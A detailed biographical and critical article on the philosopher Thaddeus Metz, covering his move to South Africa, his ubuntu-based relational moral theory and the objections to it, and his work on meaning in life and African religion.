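# Thaddeus Metz: career, main works and standing in African ethics

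## Education, university posts and the move to South Africa

Thaddeus Metz (born 1968) is an American-born philosopher who has spent most of his career at three South African universities. Philosophers know him chiefly for a moral theory he built from ideas associated with the southern African word "ubuntu", and also for his work on what makes a life meaningful. He has worked at the University of Pretoria since 2020 and is a research professor there. He had finished his training in the United States before he came to African ethics, and some of the debate about his work concerns what he carried over from that training.

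### Four terms

"Ubuntu" literally means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. Metz defined the word this way in a lecture reported in the University of Pretoria's *We should not restrict our intellectual resources to one tradition* (2021), adding that people often use it to sum up how we ought to live and treat one another. They usually explain it with one of two sayings: "a person is a person through other persons" and "I am because we are". Read morally, the first saying uses "person" partly as a term of praise, which may puzzle English speakers, who count everybody as a person. Someone becomes a full person, a decent human being, through how they relate to others.

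Analytic philosophy is the dominant style in English-speaking universities. Its practitioners define their terms, state principles as exactly as they can and test them by argument, often using small invented cases. Metz (2000) uses this method in an early article, *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, to examine the objection that God would disrespect human beings by giving them a purpose. He divides the objection into four charges and tests each in turn. On the charge of exploitation, for instance, he compares offering a starving person food in exchange for a kidney with offering it in exchange for part-time work at a soup kitchen. Most people would call the first offer exploitative, but the second is much less clearly so. He argues that a God who offered heaven in exchange for moral conduct therefore need not be exploiting anybody.

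Utilitarianism and Kantianism are the two Western moral theories that matter most for Metz's work. By a moral theory, Metz means one basic principle that captures what all right actions have in common. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, hold that right action respects persons because of their capacity for rational choice, so nobody may treat another person merely as a tool.

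The two theories often recommend the same thing, so it takes a hard case to tell them apart. In *The Motivation for "Toward an African Moral Theory"* (2007), Metz imagines a judge who must decide how to punish someone who has clearly broken a just law. A Kantian would tend to ask what the offender deserves for the deed, while a utilitarian would ask which sentence is likely to deter this offender and others. Under ubuntu, as Metz interprets it, the judge should choose the sentence most likely to bring people to think of themselves as members of one group and to act for one another's sake, which probably means one that helps to reconcile the offender with the victims.

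### From Iowa to Pretoria

Metz grew up in Iowa, according to the University of Johannesburg's *Ubuntu and the Meaning of Life*, an undated staff profile from about 2013. He took his doctorate at the Sage School of Philosophy at Cornell University with a thesis called "The Foundations of Social Contract Theory". Social contract theorists justify political authority or moral rules by an agreement that people have made or would make under suitable conditions. Metz (2026), in *Abbreviated CV*, dates the degree to 1997, and an earlier, longer *Abbreviated C.V.*, which concentrates on 2020 to 2024, gives the month as January. Both CVs list only his highest degree, and the record does not show where or what he studied before Cornell.

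Records of the next few years are nearly as sparse. The article of 2000 on God's purpose gives his address as the philosophy department of the University of Missouri–St Louis, so he held some American post after Cornell, but the address doesn't show what the post was or how long he held it. The CVs don't date his arrival at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg either. In the Johannesburg profile Metz says he has lived in South Africa for more than 13 years, and since the profile also announces a book for October 2013, he must have arrived by about 2000. That overlaps with the Missouri address, probably because journals often print an article long after its author has sent it in. He may also have moved in two steps. In the 2007 essay he writes of settling permanently in South Africa so that he could "continue lecturing" at Wits, which suggests that he had already taught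 there before he decided to stay.

The dates are firmer from 2008. *Metz from Witwatersrand to Johannesburg*, a November 2008 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, announced that Metz, then a full professor at Wits, had accepted a position as Humanities Research Professor at the University of Johannesburg. He started in 2009. His longer CV lists him as Distinguished Professor there from January 2015 to August 2020, and at Pretoria from September 2020. His author profile on The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, gives 2019 as the end of the distinguished professorship, but the CV is the better authority. The profile lists a 2017 book as published and his 2022 book as forthcoming, so it may well date from his time in the post and give the planned end of a term that the university later extended.

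These moves were short, since Wits and the University of Johannesburg are in the same city and Pretoria is the next one to the north. At Johannesburg the Senate elected him to its executive committee three times. By his own count he has supervised more than 100 research projects, among them 19 completed doctorates, and his students include the first African woman from South Africa to take a PhD in philosophy and the first from Botswana. In 2023 and 2024 he led workshops for the University of Malawi's philosophy department on running a doctoral programme.

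Since 2025 he has also been editor-in-chief of Wiley-Blackwell's *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, succeeding Hugh LaFollette, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida. LaFollette's page on the encyclopedia describes its scope as normative ethics (what people ought to do), metaethics (what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and practical ethics. The first edition came out in 2013, the second filled eleven volumes in 2020, and the editors add new and revised entries online every June. The founding editors and board members all worked at universities in North America, Europe or Australia. Metz works in Pretoria, but it is too early to say whether the contents will change under him. One early sign that they might is his own entry on the value of harmony in the ethical thought of South America, Africa and East Asia, which his page on PhilPeople, an online directory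 of philosophers, dates to 2025.

### How he came to ubuntu

Neither the thesis title nor the article of 2000 points towards African ethics. Metz explains the change most fully in the 2007 essay, which opens a special issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. In that issue, several philosophers criticise "Toward an African Moral Theory", the article in which he first set out his view.

By this account, Metz married a South African woman and had a son with her, and they settled in Johannesburg because she could find work there and be near her family, while he could go on teaching ethics. Ubuntu had nothing to do with the move. Then people began to ask him what he thought of ubuntu, and he had to reply that he didn't know. He puts this down to his education, which he calls terrific by Western standards but parochial. He knew little about African worldviews and had learned most of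 that on his own. The one exception he mentions is a metaethics course with Richard W. Miller. He says he set out to learn more because he wanted to be able to engage with the people around him and felt he owed his students material relevant to them.

He then looked for an African principle that he could teach alongside the Western principles of respect and utility, stated with the same precision and defended in the same way. Most English-language work on African ethics instead discussed the beliefs of a particular people or laid out a whole philosophical worldview. Metz says that such work is entirely worth doing, particularly after what colonialism did to African self-understanding. But it didn't give him the kind of principle he needed for a class on moral theory.

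The sayings didn't either. If the judge is told that a good person relates to others in a positive way, he or she still doesn't know whether to suspend the sentence or impose a harsh one, since either could be for the sake of the community. A list of the values that people associate with ubuntu is not much better. A judge told to be compassionate would still have to decide whether that means compassion towards the victim or the offender, and how much compassion is compatible with treating people as equals.

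Metz says in a footnote that he prepared by reading several dozen anthropological and philosophical works on the moral beliefs of Africans, attending conferences and colloquia with people who live on the continent, and getting written comments from colleagues who knew the field. He also learned from the students in his ethics classes and from fellow members of the Ubuntu Advisory Panel, which South Africa's National Heritage Council had recently set up. This is respectable preparation for a philosopher changing fields, but he mentions no fieldwork and no study of an African language, and an anthropologist would want both. Metz replies that his project is constructive: he wanted to build a theory from moral judgements that are more common in Africa than in the West, not to describe any one people's way of life. But the theory still depends a good deal on those judgements being reported accurately,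 because he tests it against them.

Metz is almost the only witness to why he took up the subject, but his account is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering. He admits that, as a professor of ethics, he could not answer a common question about the ethics of the place where he lived. The outline of his account also fits what can be checked. His thesis on social contracts and the Kantian argument in his 2000 article are what one would expect from the training he describes, and in 2007 he still mentions his "Kantian inclinations".

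Metz is a much less reliable source on the state of the literature. Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher who wrote for the same special issue, thought there was more to find in it than Metz's article suggested. Metz reports this objection without trying to refute it, and says only that the field could use expansion either way. He was also searching, in English, for a single principle with the structure of a Western moral theory, and such a search could find almost nothing in a literature full of other kinds of moral philosophy. His essay is therefore decent evidence that few authors had written what he was looking for, but not that they should have. Ramose doubted that the analytic method could produce anything that deserved the name "African" at all.

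### Later recollections

About six years later, in the Johannesburg profile, Metz gave a more professional reason. He said that critically exploring African moral and political philosophy had been one way of integrating himself into South African academia. This is compatible with the earlier account, since the people in Johannesburg he wished to engage with presumably included his colleagues, but his emphasis in 2007 was on questions from acquaintances and a duty to students. The setting may account for some of the difference, since the university was celebrating an award he had just won and he was thanking colleagues and institutions for their recognition. But people who change subject in mid-career usually have more than one reason, and an author might leave a career motive out of an essay introducing his critics, so it seems best to accept both accounts.

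In the same profile he says that his research is distinctive for its method. He applies an analytic approach, which many would call "Anglo-American", to topics such as existentialism and ubuntu that people had thought too "fuzzy" for it. He also expected to finish a book on the ethics and politics of ubuntu the following year. Oxford University Press instead published two books, one on the ethics in 2022 and one on the politics in 2026.

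The most recent account is a chapter, *Philosophy: Making Philosophical Discoveries* (2025), which Metz wrote for *On Discovery*, a collection edited by Jonathan Jansen on how scholars in different disciplines produce knowledge. Using his own life as the setting, he describes three kinds of move that tend to produce new and influential philosophy in English, and he offers strategic advice to beginners who might want to try them:

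1. Apply a new method to an issue that people have long treated in other ways.
2. Look for data that existing theories don't explain, and develop a theory that accounts for these as well as for the data that the existing theories can handle.
3. Find an assumption that two long-standing opponents share, and put forward an alternative to both that does without it.

Each move is easy to match to something in his work on ubuntu. The first is nearly what he said about himself in the Johannesburg profile. The second describes his method in 2007, when he took moral judgements widespread in Africa but not in the West and asked which principle best explained them. The third fits his observation that the better-known theories locate what matters morally in something about the individual, such as well-being or agency, while his own locates it in relationships between people.

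The fit may be a little too good. A scholar looking back over decades of publications tends to see strategy in what was partly accident, especially when he is writing a chapter of advice to young philosophers. In the 2007 essay, written much closer to the events, Metz gives chance a larger part, with details such as a marriage, a new city and a question he couldn't answer. But the search for something new wasn't only hindsight, since he had already stipulated in 2007 that he was looking for an African theory that differed from the Western ones, because he thought such a theory would matter to moral and political philosophers everywhere.

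## The moral theory drawn from ubuntu, 2007 to 2026

Metz published "Toward an African Moral Theory" in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2007 and has been reworking its central principle ever since. A revised edition with the same main argument came out in Isaac Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). Metz is looking for a single principle that doesn't rest on God or the ancestors and that sub-Saharan Africans have good reason to accept given what they already believe.

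Metz claims only that the principle fits certain moral judgements better than the other principles he found in writing on African ethics. He doesn't claim that it is true, or that it is better supported than utilitarianism or Kantianism. In his essay for the 2007 symposium, he also left open whether those judgements are sound.

### The judgements he starts from

Metz's main method is reflective equilibrium, adjusting a general principle and particular moral judgements until they fit together. A good principle should entail the judgements and explain them. He starts from twelve judgements that he attributes to sub-Saharan Africans, whereas philosophers who use this method usually start from judgements that they hold themselves or think everybody shares. He thinks Westerners hold six of the twelve to about the same extent: that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, to have sex with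 someone without her consent, to deceive people (except in defence of oneself or others), to steal things one doesn't need, to break a promise for a small gain, and to discriminate by race when allocating opportunities. All twelve concern acts that are wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is always a reason against them, though a weightier reason may justify them.

The other six are more common in Africa, according to Metz. Many Africans think it wrong, at least to some degree:

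- to make policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus. In many small communities discussion went on until everyone could accept a compromise, and the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu has proposed a democracy without parties on this model.
- to make retribution a central aim of criminal justice instead of reconciliation. Metz's best-known example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with the political crimes of the apartheid era.
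- to create wealth mainly by competing instead of cooperating.
- to distribute wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need. The anti-apartheid leader Walter Sisulu said that if the milk of one cow is enough for you, ubuntu expects you to give away the milk of your second.
- to ignore other people and the community's customs. Metz repeats a story about a convent where the German nuns went on knitting or sewing after their chores while the African nuns sat and talked, and each group thought the other morally lacking.
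- to fail to marry and have children.

Metz presents these as tendencies and doesn't suggest that every African society holds them. His evidence is mostly the writing of philosophers and anthropologists. It also includes one convent, which is a small sample.

Farland (2007), in *‘African Intuitions’ and Moral Theory*, doubted that the judgements were of the right sort to carry a theory. He noted, for instance, that the Zulu had sometimes imposed the death penalty for murder, which looks like retribution. In his reply to the symposium, *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, Metz answered that the passage Farland quoted didn't give the reason for the penalty, which might have been to deter others or to protect the community from angry ancestors. This is a fair answer, though the ambiguous passage doesn't support Metz's view either.

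Farland also had a more technical worry about pro tanto wrongness. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who first worked out the idea, applied it to general features of acts, such as harming somebody, whereas failing to have children is more like a particular sort of behaviour that people frown on. Metz admitted that he had collected a "motley bunch" of judgements, and said he should go back to the literature to see if he could make them more uniform. He still thought that a moral theory ought to explain why such behaviour is wrong to some degree, if a great many people are confident that it is.

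### Six candidate principles

Metz found six principles in the literature, or suggested by it, and tested each against the twelve judgements.

1. Respect human dignity, understood as the value of human life. Lies and broken promises needn't threaten anybody's life. They might do so in a small community that depends on cooperation to hunt or farm, but many Africans think them wrong in large modern societies too.
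2. Promote the well-being of others. Wiredu and another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwame Gyekye, have both written in this vein. A secret theft might increase total well-being, though, and most people would still call it wrong.
3. Promote the well-being of others without violating anyone's rights. This is Gyekye's "moderate communitarianism". Metz objects that consensus, cooperation and tradition are often inefficient ways of making people better off.
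4. Realise yourself by relating well to others.
5. Stand in solidarity with groups whose survival is under threat. Lovemore Mbigi and Jenny Maree say this in one of the first books on ubuntu. It is too narrow, since people should keep their promises even when that does nothing for the poor.
6. Produce harmony and reduce discord. Metz takes this from Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and who called social harmony the greatest good.

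Metz prefers the last. His case against Gyekye is probably the weakest of his five rejections. Metz appeals to "much social science" in favour of majority rule, markets and unconventional behaviour, but he doesn't name any of it, and the objection would fail if consensus turned out to be good for people.

The principle of self-realisation is probably the most common interpretation of ubuntu in the literature, and it fits easily with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Metz objects that it makes a person's duties to others depend on what is good for that person. Suppose you need a kidney to survive and nobody will give you one. You can go on relating well to people only if you stay alive, so the principle would seem to allow you to kill someone for their kidney.

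Jason van Niekerk, then writing a doctorate on ubuntu at Wits, defended self-realisation in the symposium. According to Metz, he replied that killers would damage their own characters too badly to develop any further. Metz asked what would happen if the killer took a pill to forget the deed. They also disagreed about a sinking ferry with too few lifeboats. Metz thought that people whose only basic reason for acting was their own development could never give up a place in a lifeboat. Van Niekerk compared a life to a story, which one refusal to give up a place could spoil beyond repair. Metz compared it to a four-part piece of chamber music, in which the third and fourth parts may be worth staying for even if a bad second part ruins the piece as a whole.

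The forgetting pill is not a problem for anyone who thinks a life can be spoiled even if the person doesn't remember why, and Metz saw that van Niekerk could use the comparison with a story here too. Metz's better argument is about reasons. Van Niekerk's good person helps others for their own sake, and so presumably believes they are worth helping for their own sake. But van Niekerk's theory implies that this belief is false, because it grounds every basic reason in the helper's own development. Being a good person would then require a mistaken belief about morality, which would be odd.

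### What harmony means

Without a definition of harmony, "produce harmony" is nearly as vague as the sayings about ubuntu. In the article, Metz defines harmony as a combination of two relationships. The first is identifying with others, which he also calls shared identity. It involves thinking of yourself as part of a "we", having the others count you in, sharing ends with them and coordinating to achieve those ends. Saying "we Zulus" isn't enough to share an identity with the Zulu people, because they must also count you in. The second is solidarity, or good-will, which means caring about people and helping them for their own sake. It includes being glad when things go well for them and sorry when they don't.

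Shared identity and solidarity can exist without each other. The workers and managers of a company may think of themselves as one group with common projects, though the workers seldom work for the managers' sake. For solidarity without identity, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms, each pressing a button that sends the other a meal or some money. Neither knows who is helping him. If Metz had to choose, he would usually prefer solidarity, and he notes that the party that enforced apartheid had plenty of shared identity. But he thinks it best to have both, which is roughly what English speakers mean by friendship, or by love in a broad sense.

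According to Metz's 2007 principle, what makes an act right is that it promotes a shared identity rooted in good-will. Acts that don't promote this, and that tend to divide people and create ill-will between them, are to that degree wrong. Under this principle, killing, lying and stealing are wrong because they are unfriendly. Consensus promotes shared identity because the group comes to be of one mind, while a majority vote leaves some people on the losing side. Having children also promotes shared identity, by making the "we" larger.

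Under this principle, the judge in Metz's symposium essay should choose the sentence most likely to reconcile the offender with the victims, whereas the sayings about ubuntu had left the choice open. The judge must still work out which sentence that is, and people who accept the principle could easily reach different answers.

Metz also used the example of a judge to argue against sympathetic impartiality, a principle he had left out of the original six. Wiredu had called this principle, the basis of the golden rule, the first principle of all morals. After Ramose brought up Wiredu's work in the symposium, Metz admitted that he should have discussed it. He objected that hardly any judge would want to be punished, so a judge who treated offenders as he would like to be treated could never punish anyone.

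### From promoting harmony to respecting people

The 2007 principle is consequentialist, meaning that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its results. Metz briefly acknowledged the difficulty in the article, and in the symposium essay he said outright that such a principle was implausible and needed refining. Allen Wood, an American philosopher known for his work on Kant, argued in the same issue that if harmony is simply something to produce, people must treat others badly whenever this would bring even a small gain in harmony in the long run. If the judge could calm a divided town by convicting an innocent man, and nobody would ever find out, a conviction could well be the right verdict under the 2007 principle.

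Metz wrote that he was "absolutely convinced" by this criticism. Wood proposed that people should live harmoniously themselves instead of trying to maximise the harmony in the world. Metz thought this worth considering, but at the time he preferred to keep harmony as a goal and limit how people may pursue it. One version of these limits ruled out using substantial discord as a means, except in proportion against those who had been discordant, and the other ruled out degrading anyone's dignity.

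Metz disagreed with Wood's other suggestion, that harmony is valuable only as a means. Wood thought that small societies with few resources had prized harmony because they needed it to survive. Metz replied that many African intellectuals also want more of it in modern industrial societies. This doesn't settle much, since people in a modern city could want harmony because it improves their well-being. Metz's better argument is that killing, stealing and deceiving are plausibly wrong because they are unfriendly.

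Metz (2011) developed the new version in an article on human rights in South Africa. He imagines a doctor who could kill one fairly healthy person and use her organs to save three others. Killing her might preserve more friendly relationships, but he holds that it would still be wrong. He concludes that people should honour friendly relationships instead of producing as many as possible. Roughly, they should be as friendly as they can and encourage friendliness in others, without using very unfriendly means.

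Metz argues that the person on the operating table is inviolable because she has dignity, a worth higher than that of anything else on the planet. Her dignity comes from her capacity to identify with others and show them solidarity, whether or not she uses it. If dignity came from actually being in community, a prisoner in solitary confinement would have none, yet the problem with solitary confinement is that it degrades the prisoner's dignity. A scoundrel has as much dignity as Nelson Mandela. Some people have a greater capacity for community than others, but everyone above a certain threshold has equal dignity.

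On this account, human rights violations are serious degradations of that capacity, usually in the form of extreme unfriendliness. Torturers and slaveholders treat their victims as separate and inferior, frustrate their aims, harm them and are hostile to their good. But Metz isn't a pacifist, so he holds that very unfriendly treatment need not degrade people if it is necessary to prevent or correct comparable unfriendliness on their part.

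In the 2011 version, the judge may punish only if punishment is necessary to protect potential victims or compensate actual ones, and may never knowingly convict the innocent man, who has done nothing unfriendly. This version also helps answer an objection from Farland that Metz was not sure he could answer in 2007. Farland argued that if harmony is the only goal, an act that serves it is not wrong at all, so the theory cannot judge it pro tanto wrong. The 2011 version holds that some ways of treating people are wrong to some degree in themselves, whatever their results.

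The exception works less well when nobody is at fault. Metz wants to allow the quarantine of a man with a deadly, easily spread disease, and he justifies this by supposing that the man refuses to isolate himself, which would be unfriendly. But some carriers are small children or don't know they are ill. They haven't misused any capacity, yet most people would think the authorities may still confine them.

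The revision may also have left Metz's theory unable to support the duty to have children, one of the six judgements that were supposed to make it African. In 2007 he gave this duty as a reason for keeping harmony as a goal, since people who have children create new relationships. A couple who decide against children don't degrade anybody's capacity for friendship, so it is hard to see how the new principle could give them such a duty. The 2011 article doesn't settle the matter, because in it Metz applies his principle to South Africa's Bill of Rights and not to the twelve judgements he started from.

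### Who counts, and how much

Metz's theory bases dignity on a capacity, which is a problem if some human beings lack it. In 2011 he accepted that a very small number do, such as infants born without most of their brain. He replied that Kantians have the same problem, and that beings without dignity can still have moral status, meaning that people owe them duties directly. They may have this status because they can feel pain, or because they can be loved even if they can't love.

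He developed the second idea in an article on moral status in 2012. *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values* (Metz, 2017) states the central claim, which is roughly that the better able a being is in principle to form communal relationships with ordinary human beings, the higher its moral status. So status comes in degrees, and animals can have some. Kai Horsthemke, whom Metz was answering, called the view speciesist. The objection has some force, because the standard is specifically a relationship with human beings. An intelligent animal that formed close bonds with its own kind but couldn't form any with people would apparently rank below a dog that could bond with people.

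### Oyowe's dilemma

Oyowe (2013), then a lecturer in philosophy at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued that Metz could not have both community and human rights. His example is a gay person in a community that abhors homosexuality and sees it as a threat to its harmony. Oyowe saw three ways for Metz to deal with the conflict:

- If the individual's freedom wins, Metz's theory is a version of liberalism and no longer communitarian.
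- If harmony wins, rights are only as good as their effects on the community.
- If the two count equally, the theory gives no guidance just when people need it.

Metz (2014) replied that Oyowe had misread him. Metz recognises one basic good, people's capacity for communal relationship, which everybody must respect. He doesn't treat freedom and harmony as two goods that someone must weigh against each other. Locking a man in a small cage for decades for having gay sex would badly stunt his capacity to be friendly and would itself be very unfriendly to him. It would therefore violate his rights, however much harmony it brought the neighbours.

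This is a good answer to the dilemma as Oyowe framed it, and it gives the clearest statement of the revised principle, that an act is wrong insofar as it degrades a person's special ability to take part in mutual relationships of identity and solidarity. That ability includes both being friendly to others and being befriended by them. On this view, "A person is a person through other persons" means that people should develop their humanness by prizing friendly relationships with those who have this ability. This wording is closer to van Niekerk's than the 2007 principle's was, but the reason for acting is still the other person's dignity.

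The cage is an easy case. It is less clear what the theory would require of the neighbours if they refused to have anything to do with the gay man, since Metz also holds that friendship is valuable partly because people come together of their own accord.

That remark had already led Oyowe to a deeper objection. If community has to be voluntary to have this value, then perhaps the capacity for free choice is what gives people dignity, as Kantians say. Metz had tried to preempt this objection in 2011 by noting that the capacity for free choice differs from the capacity for community, since someone can make choices that have nothing to do with other people. Oyowe answered that the question was which capacity is more fundamental. Metz doesn't address this in his 2014 reply, which concentrates on the dilemma.

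### The two Oxford books

In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz compares the revised principle with utilitarianism and Kantianism, which he had put off doing in 2007. He argues that both rivals rest on an individualist premise, since a person's well-being or autonomy can be described without mentioning anybody else. If people's capacity for harmonious relationships is what matters instead, the basic duty is to respect that capacity. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), he adds that the principle draws on relational values from some other traditions of the Global South as well as the African one.

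Not everyone agrees that Metz had to give up consequentialism. In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Woodard uses some of Metz's ideas to build a collective consequentialist version of Gyekye's ethics.

Metz's political sequel, *A Relational Theory of Justice* (2026), argues that economic, political and legal institutions should be responsive to people's ability to commune with others and be communed with by them. Most Western philosophers of justice start from features that people have on their own, such as autonomy or self-ownership. Some African, feminist, Marxist and Confucian critics have instead appealed to relationships as a reason not to base institutions on justice at all. Metz disagrees with both groups and thinks that taking relationships seriously leads to a different kind of justice. Booksellers listed the book for 18 November 2026, so reviewers have had less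 than three weeks with it. (Its author note dates Metz's move to South Africa to 2004, which supports the idea that he first came to teach and settled later.)

*A Relational Theory of Justice* covers distributive, compensatory, criminal, transitional and global justice, along with civil liberties and war. The section titles in Metz's draft contents give an idea of his positions. On distribution, he defends egalitarianism "without neutrality or autonomy", so he shares some conclusions with liberals but not their reasons. He favours democracy without majority rule, which takes up the judgement about consensus from 2007. He separates compensation from restoration, and holds that people can owe compensation even for harms they didn't cause. He also favours foreign aid that doesn't aim at development, at least as donors usually understand the word.

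Metz's views on criminal and transitional justice show how far he has moved from Tutu, the source of his principle. Tutu called his book about the Truth and Reconciliation Commission *No Future Without Forgiveness*, and the commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes. Metz has sections on reconciliation without forgiveness and reconciliation without amnesty. He treats just punishment as a way of mending injustice, and he lists imprisonment alongside the death penalty as an unjust type of penalty. In 2007 he required only that a judge find a sentence that would help to reconcile the offender with the victims, but by 2026 he seems to hold that this sentence could not ordinarily be prison.

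## Meaning in life, law, religion and AI: his other work and his co-authors

In his first book, *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz looks for one basic principle that captures what makes a person's life meaningful, much as he had done for right action. He leaves aside whether the human race as a whole has a point. His first book on ubuntu followed nine years later.

### What makes a life meaningful

Metz takes meaning to be something that is good for its own sake, comes in degrees and differs from happiness. Someone who spent decades attached to a machine that produced pleasant experiences might well be happy, but few people would call that life meaningful. In a summary he wrote for Morioka's *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), a collection of responses to his book by thirteen critics, Metz says that people who talk about meaning have in mind a family of related ideas rather than a single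 one. These include pursuing a purpose, going beyond oneself, deserving admiration and having a life that makes a good story.

On the way to the book, in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, Metz asked what Mother Teresa, Mandela, Darwin, Einstein, Dostoyevsky and Picasso might have in common. His answer in the book is the "fundamentality theory". A life is more meaningful the more the person uses reason in ways that are positively oriented towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, or negatively oriented towards what threatens them. Fundamental conditions are those that account for much else in human life, roughly as being H2O accounts for much else about water. Goetz (2014), in a review also headed *Meaning in Life*, quotes the full principle, which has some further clauses:

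- The person must not violate certain moral constraints against "degrading sacrifice".
- The worse parts of the life should cause better parts towards its end, in a way that makes for a compelling and ideally original story.
- A life loses meaning the more the person is negatively oriented towards the fundamental conditions, or the worse it goes as a story. Metz thinks that blowing up the Sphinx would take meaning away from a life, whereas an idle afternoon merely fails to add any.

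Mandela's life fits nearly all of this. He used his reason to oppose discrimination and tyranny and to free people from them, and people need that freedom to reason and choose for themselves. His years in prison also helped make him the leader who could negotiate the end of apartheid, so a bad part of his life led to a better one.

Metz tests rival theories by asking whether they entail and explain judgements that English-speaking philosophers widely share. Subjectivists, for example, hold that a person's life is meaningful if they get what they want or achieve what they care about. Metz objects that someone who cared only about collecting bottle caps could then have a meaningful life by collecting enough of them. He used the same procedure for ubuntu in 2007, and the main difference is whose judgements he starts from. In both cases, the theory should appeal mostly to people who share those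 judgements.

The two theories differ more in substance than in method. Metz's moral theory is about relationships, but his theory of meaning centres on an individual's use of reason, a rather Kantian idea. In the latter, community is one of the fundamental conditions towards which people can direct their reason. The theories are compatible, since what makes an act right need not be what makes a life meaningful. But the difference suggests that he is less of a relational thinker overall than readers of his work on ubuntu would expect.

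Iddo Landau objects in *Conceptualizing great meaning in life* that the theory is too broad, because merely understanding Einstein's or Darwin's views could then make a life highly meaningful. Metz (2014) defended the theory in *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, and in his 2015 summary he still counted learning about the deep facets of human life, as well as discovering them, as a source of great meaning. Metz can reply that Einstein used his reason much more than Einstein's readers do. But then the theory needs a way to measure how much reason a person has used, and the words "robust" and "sophisticated" in his summary do little to provide one. He still seems content with the general result, since he argues in a 2026 chapter listed on PhilPeople that doing philosophy can in itself make a philosopher's life notably meaningful.

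Goetz, who is attracted to the view that pleasure makes life worth living, asks why anyone should choose meaning over happiness when the two conflict, since Metz holds that both are good for their own sake. If death is the end and Goetz could have a long and happy life by using Stalin's methods, why should he give that up for meaning? Metz's principle doesn't answer this, because it explains what meaning is, not how much it matters compared with happiness. But anyone who believes in more than one basic good has the same difficulty.

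Another dispute is about whether meaning belongs to the parts of a life or to the whole. Metz thinks it belongs to both. His example is the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives one day until he has filled it with worthwhile activities. Metz argues that repeating even that day until he died would make the man's life less meaningful than moving on to other things. Hasko von Kriegstein, writing in Morioka's collection, accepts that variety can matter but replies that the extra meaning could still belong to the parts, since how meaningful a day is may depend on the days around it. This seems right as far as it goes, and accepting it would simplify Metz's theory without making him give up much.

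### God, the soul and African religion

In the book, Metz objects to the common view that no life has meaning without God. The usual version of this view is that people's lives are meaningful insofar as they fulfil a purpose God has given them. Metz still holds, as he did in his 2000 article, that God could give people a purpose without disrespecting them. But he argues that God could be *necessary* for meaning only by being utterly unlike anything in nature, and therefore outside time and without parts. It is hard to see how such a being could form a purpose or create anything, since both seem to take time.

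He also argues that many believers hold views that are in tension. They think there is no meaning without God, and they claim to know that some lives are meaningful, but they don't claim to know that God exists. A believer could reply that our confidence that Mandela's life mattered is itself evidence for God.

Metz's *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life* (2019) is a short survey of four positions: that God or a soul is necessary for meaning, that neither is necessary, that one or both would greatly add to it, and that one or both would substantially detract from it. Most religious philosophers in the field now take the third position, because they find it hard to deny that Einstein's life would have had some meaning even in a world without God. Metz answers that if pleasing God would make a life much more meaningful, displeasing God would presumably make it less meaningful by just as much,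 so the net gain is uncertain. He also worries that the infinite meaning available to an immortal soul would make Einstein's finite life look meaningless by comparison.

In *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2024), Metz debates these questions with Joshua Seachris, who defends the religious side. Seachris argues that objective values depend on God, and that if a finite life of love and understanding has some meaning, an eternal one would have more. In one reply, Metz draws on his reading outside the Western tradition. He thinks the longing for eternal life, which may seem to be a deep part of human nature, is much rarer among people brought up in Confucian, Hindu or traditional African settings than among those raised in the Abrahamic faiths. Near the end of *Meaning in Life* (2013), he wrote that he still craved immortality himself, but that "a wish is just a wish".

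More people have probably met Metz's views on meaning in life through his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Meaning of Life*, than through either book. He published the entry in 2007 and last revised it in June 2026. The first version cited nearly all the analytic work on the topic, and he says there is now far too much for that. Metz is a party to many of the disputes he describes, and he reports his own arguments alongside other people's. He confines the entry to analytic philosophy and lists books on non-Western traditions separately. This keeps the entry manageable, but it is a little surprising because he has spent two decades urging his colleagues to read African work.

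Metz has written about African religion mainly with co-authors. In a 2021 article in *The Monist*, he and Motsamai Molefe presented traditional African religion as a form of monotheism that philosophers have neglected. They then wrote *African Philosophy of Religion and Western Monotheism* (2024) with Kirk Lougheed, who had worked on the value of God as a postdoctoral fellow at Pretoria from 2020 to 2022.

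In an interview with Eze and Metz, *Emergent Issues in African Philosophy*, Kwasi Wiredu said that the concept of the supernatural made no sense in any African worldview he knew of. If he was right, Metz's distinction between supernatural and natural sources of meaning may be hard to apply to African thought. Wiredu also denied that African morality depends on religion, which supports Metz's decision to look for a moral principle that doesn't.

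### Co-authors in ethics and law

Michael Eze asked most of the questions in the Wiredu interview, but Metz made one useful point. When Wiredu defended the view that people must earn personhood by maturing morally, Eze wondered what this implied for human rights. Metz suggested that the worry came from treating personhood and moral status as the same thing, when someone could fail to be a person in Wiredu's sense and still be owed decent treatment. Wiredu agreed, and added in support that his own people, the Akan, believe every human being contains a speck of the divine.

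Wiredu's remarks on consensus are also relevant to Metz's politics. The Akan make up almost half of Ghana's population, so smaller groups can expect to lose repeatedly under majority rule. Wiredu wanted people to agree on what to do, even if they still disagree about the facts or about what would be best. Those who give way do so hoping that others will give way next time. This requires less agreement than Metz's 2007 account of consensus, in which the group is "of one mind", and it seems more achievable in a large country.

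In "The African Ethic of Ubuntu/Botho" (*Journal of Moral Education*, 2010), Metz and Joseph Gaie contrast the principle of ubuntu, or "botho" in Tswana, with the views of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg described moral development as progress towards impartial principles of justice. If Metz and Gaie are right, a child who learns to give special weight to relationships is not stuck at an early stage of moral development.

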